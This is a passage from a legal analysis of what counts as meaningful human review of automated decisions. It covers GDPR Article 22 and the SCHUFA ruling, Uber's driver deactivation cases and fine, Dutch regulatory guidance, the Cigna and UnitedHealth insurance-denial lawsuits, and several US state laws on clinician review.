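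This could matter for medical software, because a company whose risk score hospitals almost always follow may be making automated decisions itself, even if a doctor signs each one. Much would depend on whether the company, like SCHUFA, calculates scores as its own business or only processes patients' data on a hospital's instructions.

In Çapkurt's view, the Court was able to find the score decisive only because the bank was open about how often a low score led to a refusal. Where an organisation is less open, applicants and judges will struggle to show whether it broke Article 22.

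### How national authorities have applied it

The ruling alarmed Dutch public bodies, which use risk scores to choose whose tax return or benefit claim to check. In March 2024, the government's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, advised that using profiling to select someone for an extra check is probably a solely automated decision with significant effects. No Dutch law specifically authorised such profiling, so on this view all of it was unlawful.

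The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave nearly the opposite advice in October 2024. It thought public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions. They must investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand, check for it periodically, and make the profiling sufficiently known to the people affected. The profiling must not automatically have other significant effects, and its consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The cabinet adopted this advice, which Çapkurt considers questionable.

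Both sets of advisers had read the same judgment, but they disagreed, partly over whether being picked for a check is a significant effect in itself. The phrase "draws strongly" does not resolve that question. The regulator's solution also brings back the vague requirement of meaningful intervention, now as a condition for falling outside the SCHUFA ruling.

The ruling has been easier to apply to credit cases. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Because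 these disputes, like the SCHUFA case, are about credit scores, they offer little guidance on cases where a doctor reads a risk score alongside a patient's notes and examines the patient.

Lawmakers may change Article 22 before courts have settled what it means. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it in its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would clarify that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. The text was still a proposal in August 2026. The change would make it easier to argue that automation is necessary for a contract, which might reduce the incentive to fake human review. It would not define how much human involvement keeps a decision outside the article.

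### The Krakow team in two courts

Uber used software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud by drivers. Flags went to Uber's operational risk team. According to Uber, employees in Krakow, Poland, then investigated by hand, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

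On paper, this process is better than one doctor clicking "approve" 100 times, because it has two reviewers and an instruction to look beyond the software.

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam. They argued that software had made the decisions and asked for information about its logic. In March 2021, the district court ruled that the decisions were not solely automated, so the drivers had no right to that information. Gellert and colleagues explain that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description of its review team. The court therefore accepted Uber's account without examining any individual review. Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

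A month later, the same court reached the opposite result for other drivers. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated their deactivations as solely automated and gave Uber a week to reverse them. Uber had not appeared in court to defend the claim, so this judgment also rested on one side's unchallenged account.

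The four drivers in the first case appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. It held that Uber had not shown the Krakow team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber lost because it couldn't show what the team had done. The court did not find that the team had approved the software's flags without reading them.

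Several pieces of evidence were missing:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.
- It did not make the reviewers' qualifications clear, TaxiPoint reports.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

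The fourth driver, called plaintiff 3 in accounts of the case, lost because he didn't dispute Uber's claim that it had interviewed him before closing his account. That made real human intervention plausible enough for the court. Uber's message to him had also described the conduct it objected to, while the other three drivers had received no details.

He and the other three had faced the same software, risk team and protocols. Uber's process could still be lawful for one driver and unlawful for another, as with the British hiring manager who read some applicants' answers but not others'. The court therefore needed to know what had happened to each driver, not just how the process worked.

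An interview is good evidence of meaningful review because it is easy to prove and gives the reviewer information that the software never had. A driver accused of taking a detour, for example, can say that the road was closed. But the evidence is imperfect, since an employee who has already made up her mind can conduct an interview, and a careful colleague might clear up the same suspicion from traffic records without calling anybody. In medicine, the test would work for a doctor who examines a patient before accepting a diagnosis, but radiologists often never meet the people whose scans they read. For them, the nearest equivalent might be checking an earlier scan that the software didn't use.

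The whole team's override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, would also have helped. If the software had flagged 1,000 drivers in a year and the team had cleared 300, the rate would have been 30%, and it would have been hard to call the team symbolic. If the team had cleared three, the court would have had to ask whether the software was really right 99.7% of the time. Neither rate would have proved that the team looked properly at these particular drivers.

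### Who had to prove it

Under the ordinary Dutch rule, the party that relies on a legal consequence must prove the facts behind it. The drivers relied on Article 22, so they would normally have had to prove that no human had meaningfully reviewed their cases. They could hardly have done so, because any review took place in an office in Poland.

Under Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR, however, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the blog of a Leiden law professor, contrast these articles with the Dutch rule and raise the question of whether the appeal ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. On a narrower reading, the drivers alleged that the review was a sham, and Uber, the only party that knew, answered too vaguely for its denial to count. On either reading, a company that wants to rely on human review has to produce evidence of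 it, and would be wise to collect that evidence at the time of the review.

This arrangement eases the problem that review happens in the reviewer's head. A court doesn't need to determine what she was thinking if it can ask the organisation for evidence of her work and rule against the organisation when there is none. However, a thorough team could lose because it wrote little down.

The appeal court also made the driver's position harder in one respect, by reading Article 15 as giving a right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading. A driver may need information about the process to show that the decision was solely automated, but he has no right to the explanation until he has shown it. Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

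The court ordered Uber to disclose to the three successful drivers the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

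### The €824,990,000 fine

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a French human rights group took to France's regulator in 2020. The Dutch regulator handled the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator found that if a driver's ratings stayed low, the deactivation automatically became permanent. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The regulator concluded that Uber had broken the ban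 on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that a person reviewed such cases before Uber closed an account for good (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics, Uber ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

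The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, below the 4% maximum, and is the second largest under the GDPR. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by early October.

The fine is large but adds little to the law on meaningful review. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the breach to a "complete absence of human intervention". If nobody looked at a case before the software suspended the driver, the regulator doesn't have to decide how carefully someone should have looked. A hospital can learn from the fine that it must not let software make such decisions alone, but not whether 72 seconds of a doctor's time would be enough.

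The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Taken literally, this would require only a glance. Her comment was a press statement, not a legal test, but companies that read it alongside the size of the fine may hire reviewers without giving them time to review the decisions.

The fraud suspensions came before any investigation by Uber's staff, so the team in Krakow could not have made them human decisions, however good its later review. Even a temporary measure can be a significant decision if it stops someone from earning.

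If Uber produces evidence on appeal that employees took part in the permanent deactivations over low ratings, the court will have to decide whether they did enough. It could then follow the 2023 judgment and ask for case records, the reviewers' qualifications and examples of drivers whom the employees kept on the platform.

In another pending case, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a summons in a collective action, accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. The foundation's economists provisionally estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data have ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. Uber could hardly have a person consider each ride before offering it. For decisions this fast and numerous, requiring meaningful review before each one may amount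 to a ban, unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch regulator had tried to explain meaningful review a year before it fined Uber. In March 2025 it consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and it published the final guidance that July. The draft draws on the 2018 guidelines, academic research, some court decisions and the experience of the regulator's staff, and cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The regulator concedes in the draft that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

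The guidance has four headings. The table applies the topics in the draft to Uber's risk team.

| Heading | Topics in the draft | What one might ask about the Krakow team |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Relevant factors, human discretion, competence | Could employees look beyond the software's data, for instance by phoning the driver? |
| Technology and design | Automation bias, algorithm aversion, interface, routine, and the amount, context and order of data | Did they see the fraud flag before the trip records? |
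| Process | Timing, workload, authority, support | How many flags did each employee handle in a day? |
| Governance | Implementation, training, testing and monitoring | Did Uber track how often the team cleared a driver? |

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a reviewer's distrust of the software even when it is right. The regulator lists both and so avoids treating frequent disagreement with the software as proof of good review. The draft also warns that human reviewers have biases of their own.

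Under the "human" heading, the regulator wants reviewers to be free to consider information that the software lacks. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an algorithm treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud, and a person notices a misplaced comma. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge whether they need more information. This requires more than letting reviewers override a result, because an employee who sees only the data behind the software's recommendation has little reason to override it.

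According to the draft, reviewers may find it hard to defend a disagreement with the software. In its example, an interviewer thinks a job candidate lacks leadership skills but starts to doubt herself because software has given the candidate's letter a nine. The score looks precise, while she has only her experience to cite. If she had to give reasons for overriding the software but not for following it, disagreeing would be even harder.

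Pressure can also come from the employer. In one insurance example, an intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the human reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. These reviewers could have time, training and formal authority and still not be free to reach their own conclusions. A court would find little evidence of this pressure in individual files, but might find it in emails, targets or bonus schemes.

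The regulator says the draft is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process and the circumstances of each case are decisive. That is sensible, but it leaves organisations and courts without a threshold for how many bad answers make a review meaningless. A court could still use the questions to decide what evidence to ask for.

Respondents to the consultation asked for clear definitions, practical examples and an explanation of the legal status of the document under consultation, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the regulator's summary of the responses. They also asked what a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly. Some argued that meaningful review is impossible when nobody can explain an algorithm's reasoning understandably. That seems too strong, because a reviewer can sometimes check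 a result against independent evidence without knowing how the software reached it, much as a doctor can confirm a suspected fracture on an X-ray.

Others made practical suggestions, such as asking reviewers control questions to keep the work from becoming routine, and giving them a way to record disagreement with the algorithm. Such records might have given Uber some of the evidence it lacked.

The final guidance doesn't explain when an outcome is a decision or when its effects are significant. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledged this in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), and promised further work on key concepts in the law.

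Respondents also warned that organisations could blame individual reviewers for errors caused by wider choices about the system, and that having a reviewer could make the system look legitimate while leaving it less accountable. Uber's employees were not defendants in Amsterdam, and the company bore the consequences of failing to prove what they had done. A doctor who signs off a recommendation has less protection, because a patient may be able to sue her personally.

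## Lawsuits over insurance denials signed in seconds

Two proposed class actions against American health insurers, like the Uber cases, concern whether the employees who signed decisions really made them. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that doctors approved a computer's denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that software replaced doctors in deciding how much nursing care to cover. Both judges have relied mainly on what the insurers told customers about who would decide, and neither has applied a statute that requires "meaningful" review.

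### How an insurer reviews a claim

An insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds, or because a form is incomplete or the patient isn't a member. A decision to deny, delay or reduce cover on medical grounds is called an adverse determination. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, to review it first. In a 2023 investigation of Cigna's system with the Capitol Forum, the news organisation ProPublica reported that claims typically go into the insurer's computer system, then to a nurse for screening, and then to a medical director. Regulators expect the director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise.

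Insurers make coverage decisions at different times. Before treatment, a doctor may have to request the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation. During a long stay in a nursing facility, the insurer may decide when to stop paying. After treatment, it decides whether to pay the bill. Insurers can use an algorithm at any of these points. A wrong denial before or during treatment may leave the patient without care, while one after treatment leaves her with a bill.

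Individual review is also expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay for low-cost tests.

### Cigna's PXDX system

Cigna's solution was a system called PXDX, or PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to ProPublica's account, which draws on internal documents and former employees, it works as follows:

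1. Cigna draws up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each.
2. A patient has a test, and Cigna receives a claim with codes for the test and the diagnosis.
3. Software compares the codes with the list. Cigna says this lets it approve correctly coded claims automatically.
4. If the codes don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
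5. The director signs a batch of denials electronically without opening any patient's file.

One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to deny 50 claims. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whose team built the PXDX system, told ProPublica that its claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

A company presentation from 2014 shows why Cigna wanted the system. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost even $200, it would have cost more than the average denial saved, so Cigna's realistic alternative was to keep paying the claims without reading them. A law that required real review of every denial might therefore lead insurers to pay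 for cheap tests without review. Patients would presumably welcome that, although Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care.

One of the denied patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor did cite his records, so a longer review does not guarantee a sensible decision.

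Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) said PxDx checks whether a member's plan covers specific treatments. The company also says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, and only after the patient has received care, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

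### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

Cigna's records, as reported by ProPublica, show that its doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total time is

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

That is 12.5 eight-hour days for all the doctors combined. At 72 seconds per claim, the pace of the hurried hospital doctor with 100 scan recommendations, they would have needed 6,000 hours. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 78 doctors full time for 40 working days.

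The totals for individual doctors are harder to dispute because they don't depend on how Cigna measured time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. At the reported average time per claim, denying them all would have taken her about 40 hours.

The average of 1.2 seconds also limits how many claims can have received a longer look. One-minute reviews of 6,000 claims, or 2% of the total, would have used up the entire 100 hours, so at least 98% of the claims must have taken less than a minute. If the records are accurate, this is strong evidence about Cigna's general practice.

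The 1.2-second average is weaker evidence about any one patient. If the doctors spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims and 0.2 seconds on each of the other 299,000, the pace the former Cigna doctor described, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. A patient who sued over a single denial would need a record of what the doctor did with her claim, though in this example it would very probably be one of those reviewed in 0.2 seconds.

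The average doesn't show that a denial was wrong, either. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim gives a different one, a second may be enough to compare the codes. But this defence holds only if the decision required no medical judgment. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A director who spent ten minutes on a claim would have had little information to consider.

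### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

The six patients in the Cigna case had health plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Under ERISA, a company that administers a plan is a fiduciary and must act in members' interests and follow the plan's terms. The patients alleged that, under Cigna's policies, decisions on medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that medical directors had made the decisions, because the patients' complaint described doctors using PxDx.

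Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reply in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed, without deciding, that he owed Cigna's reading of the plan the greatest deference the law allows. Even so, he held that Cigna could not read the plan's wording as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading would conflict with the plan's plain language.

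The judge ruled on what the words mean. The claim that Cigna's doctors did no more than push a button is still unproven, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true.

The patients brought three claims:

- **Denial of benefits.** Drozd dismissed this claim for all six, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.
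- **Breach of fiduciary duty.** This survived for three patients, on the basis that Cigna had allegedly broken the plan's terms by leaving decisions to PxDx.
- **Unfair competition under California law.** This survived for two. It relies on a state law under which only a competent licensed physician or other health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

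To recover benefits, a patient has to show that Cigna owed her money. Under the fiduciary claim, she instead challenges how Cigna makes its decisions, and she can ask for an injunction requiring it to change its process. An average across 300,000 claims is much more useful for that challenge than for showing that Cigna owed one patient money.

Drozd made one factual finding, which favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had sent no such letter to three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims, and they lost the two legal claims that depended on its use. The patients had to show that the software had been involved even though Cigna held the records, whereas Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't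 show what its reviewers had done.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The admission seems more important than the denial, because a simple list of codes can leave a doctor with as little to decide as advanced AI can.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with *Snyder*, another class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did.

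### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers offer an alternative to Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. UnitedHealth eventually denied each plaintiff cover for post-acute care, which follows a serious illness or injury. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing her with similar patients.

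The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. They allege that UnitedHealth followed the tool's estimate regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's criteria. When patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth allegedly sent them another denial immediately. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

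That last figure may be a poor guide to the denials nobody appealed. If ten of 1,000 patients appeal and nine win, the reversal rate is 90%, but the other 990 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But many patients with good cases give up or never appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

According to the 2025 order, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. By 2026, it said that it had begun using the tool in July 2019, but that the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions was a "faulty premise." The court has not settled what role the tool played.

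In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. He allowed the other two because he could resolve them by checking whether UnitedHealth had complied with its own insurance documents. The first is breach of contract. The documents state that UnitedHealth's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and the plaintiffs argue that software made them instead. The second is breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other party of what a contract promises.

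He dismissed a separate claim of insurance bad faith because it would have required him to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers make decisions. The court can therefore ask whether clinicians made the decisions, but not whether the insurer's method was good. These questions may be hard to separate. If a care coordinator copied the tool's estimate into a form and a doctor signed it, the judge would need some idea of what counts as making a decision. Drozd's ruling on the button would help the plaintiffs, but it doesn't bind a court in Minnesota. UnitedHealth's wording is looser than Cigna's, since "clinical services staff" may include people who aren't doctors.

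### What the plaintiffs may see

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. A judge refused in September 2025, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, issued in March 2026 by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, specifies what the company must hand over.

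| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Pressure on staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
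| Oversight | Documents on its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the board members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Reviewers | Names and contact details of those who helped decide to end cover for 300 patients | The same details for the rest of the proposed class |

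The staff records may be the most revealing because they could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded employees for following nH Predict or punished them for departing from it, which individual case files might not show. The reviewers in the 300 cases could also testify about how free they were to disagree with it.

A useful next step would be to compare the care that nH Predict estimated for those 300 patients with the care that UnitedHealth covered. A close match in nearly every case would support the plaintiffs, although an accurate tool and careful reviewers could also produce one. Without the tool's rules and data, the plaintiffs will find it harder to show that its estimates were unsound, but they can prove that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who would decide without showing this.

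Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its policies and training material from 2017 onwards, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after it adopted the tool. She cited a US Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show whether the cause was the software or a stricter policy that managers adopted at the same time.

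The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide the review it had promised. On this theory, a customer could have lost money even if every denial was medically correct. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late. They had not yet applied for class certification at that point, and the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

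### The limits of relying on a promise

These cases show that a court can object to rubber-stamping without first defining meaningful review. An insurer that says a doctor will make the decision has to let one do so, and Drozd relied only on the ordinary meaning of the words to reject Cigna's reading.

However, the patient's protection depends on the insurer's wording. If UnitedHealth's documents had said that software might determine how much care to cover, the surviving contract claim would have been much weaker. California patients have more protection because the state law in the Cigna case applies whatever the plan says. Drozd observed that insurers there can no longer offer a lower premium for cover without a health professional's review. Several states have since passed laws that describe the reviewer's task in more detail.

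The reasoning also doesn't settle less extreme cases. It is easy to conclude that a doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds hasn't decided them. But if she spends two minutes on each, reads the software's summary and nearly always agrees, the words "by a Medical Director" don't establish whether her review is enough.

### Who chooses the cases a clinician sees

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have taken the same position, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who have a financial interest in fewer denials. She accepts that the insurers' claim is technically true but argues that the technology determines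 "which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for prior authorisation. Its software approves 700 immediately and sends the other 300 to clinicians, who deny 90. The insurer can truthfully say that people made all 90 denials, but the software determined which 300 patients faced a 30% chance of denial and which 700 faced none.

The insurer can reasonably argue that automatic approval gives 700 patients a quick answer in their favour, and that nobody loses cover without human review because a clinician considers the other 300 requests. This defence holds if the clinicians do assess those requests, which is in dispute in both lawsuits. If PXDX worked as ProPublica described, the routing was in effect the decision, because the medical directors signed whatever the software sent them.

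The software could have a great deal of influence even if the clinicians are careful. An insurer could measure that influence by mixing 100 of the automatically approved requests in with the 300, without telling the clinicians which ones they were. If the clinicians denied 30% of the 300 but only two of the 100, the software would be finding requests with real problems. If they denied 25 of the 100 instead, many of the 700 approved patients had requests no stronger than those the clinicians refused, and were approved only because of how the software sorted them.

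Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for the requests that software sends to clinicians and those it doesn't. Most insurers don't provide that much detail, so a patient who receives a denial usually can't find out why a clinician reviewed her request.

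## American laws that spell out the reviewer's task

Since 2024, several American states have passed laws that describe what a clinician must do before a health insurer denies care on medical grounds. These duties don't depend on what the insurer wrote in its plan, unlike the promises at issue in the Cigna and UnitedHealth suits. The clearest laws list the information a reviewer must consider. Others require independent judgment, a standard nearly as vague as "meaningful review", and one requires the reviewer to do little more than take part.

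### Six state laws

Under AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), in effect since January 2025, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity. The clinician must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history, as applicable, and individual circumstances.

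The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June, copies that list almost word for word. Its limit on software is looser, because it bars AI only from being the "sole means" of denying care and allows algorithms to approve requests.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The legislature had considered an earlier version that banned outright the use of AI to deny claims, but the final text doesn't mention AI and regulates the medical director instead. The law took effect at the end of June 2026.

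The other three laws apply mainly from January 1, 2027. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses Arizona's phrases about judgment and sole reliance. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) lets software issue a denial after a qualified person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer (a clinician from a comparable field) "participates". The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do the initial review but requires a suitably qualified clinician to make any decision to deny.

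| State | Who must review | What the reviewer must do | Limit on AI | What the insurer must record or attest | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues | Review and consider the provider's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | May not deny, delay or modify care | Reasons for the denial, with the responsible clinician's name and direct phone number for the provider | Health plan regulator, with penalties for each failure; insurance commissioner for insurers |
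| Washington | Licensed clinician acting within her scope of practice | Review and consider the same three things | Not the "sole means" | Credentials of the clinician with oversight; yearly share of denials "aided" by AI | Insurance commissioner, who can audit AI policies |
| Arizona | Insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually, with independent medical judgment | No sole reliance on any other source | Nothing new, but an older law requires a signed explanation | The act names nobody |
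| Utah | Someone who knows the patient's condition, or who consults a specialist who does | Exercise independent medical judgment, with an exception for the specialist route | No sole reliance on any other source | Detailed reasons for the denial; disclosure that the insurer uses AI | Insurance Department collects statistics, but the act adds no penalty |
| Georgia | Qualified review agent or entity, with a clinical peer | Conduct a review in which the peer participates | May not "supersede" the peer's judgment | Nothing new | Insurance commissioner, through existing rules for review agents |
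| Iowa | Physician in the same or a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester isn't a physician | Make the decision | Not the "sole basis" | Signed reasons; attestation of the reviewer's qualifications | Insurance commissioner, who can suspend a review company for a pattern of breaches |

California's ban on delay could also affect software that only sorts requests. Software that approves most requests at once and holds the rest for a clinician has arguably delayed the rest on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer would answer that the law requires a clinician to see a request before anyone denies it, and that this takes time. That reading seems more sensible. Washington's law raises the same question, because software that routes requests without human help is the only means of the delay.

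### A doctor who spends five seconds on each file

Suppose an insurer employs a doctor who is licensed in the state, practises the same specialty as the doctor requesting the care, and has full authority to overrule the software. The software sends her proposed denials, each with a summary and draft reasons. She opens them one at a time and confirms each after five seconds, a pace of 720 an hour. She almost certainly breaks the California and Washington laws, probably breaks Arizona's and Utah's, and may well comply with Georgia's. Whether she breaks Iowa's is harder to judge.

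In California and Washington, the reviewer has to consider three kinds of information, including the provider's recommendation and the patient's history. These two rarely fit into 20 words, which is about what a person can read in five seconds at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. A court could therefore find that a five-second review breached the law without deciding what the reviewer was thinking.

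The insurer might reply that its software condensed everything onto one screen. Neither law expressly requires the reviewer to open the original records, so this defence would be stronger if she spent a minute on a good summary. But if the software had left out the one test result that justified the treatment, she would have no way of noticing. Legislators can close this gap by requiring review of the medical record itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), Indiana has barred insurers from using automated systems to reduce the billing level of a claim on medical grounds unless a person reviews the patient's medical record. A failed Louisiana bill would have required the signature of a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record".

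Arizona's requirement of individual review would stop a doctor from signing 50 denials with one click, but this doctor opens each file separately. Whether she relied "solely" on the software depends on what she read. If she looked only at the proposed denial, she broke the law. If she also glanced at the diagnosis code, she can say that she relied on something besides the software. The case then depends on whether her judgment was independent, and five seconds gave her little time to form one.

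She faces the same questions in Utah. There, a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition may consult a specialist who does, and then doesn't have to exercise independent medical judgment. She still can't rely solely on the specialist's recommendation, but it is unclear what else she should rely on if not her own judgment. Utah generally requires a doctor to decide appeals, but it doesn't expressly require one to make the first denial.

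In Iowa, most of her paperwork would be in order. She has the right specialty, she signs the reasons that the software drafted, and the attestation about her training is true. The remaining question is whether AI was the "sole basis" for the denial, which could mean at least three things:

- No person took part. She did, so on this reading the insurer complies.
- Nobody considered any information apart from the software's recommendation. On this reading, the insurer complies if she also read one line of the patient's notes.
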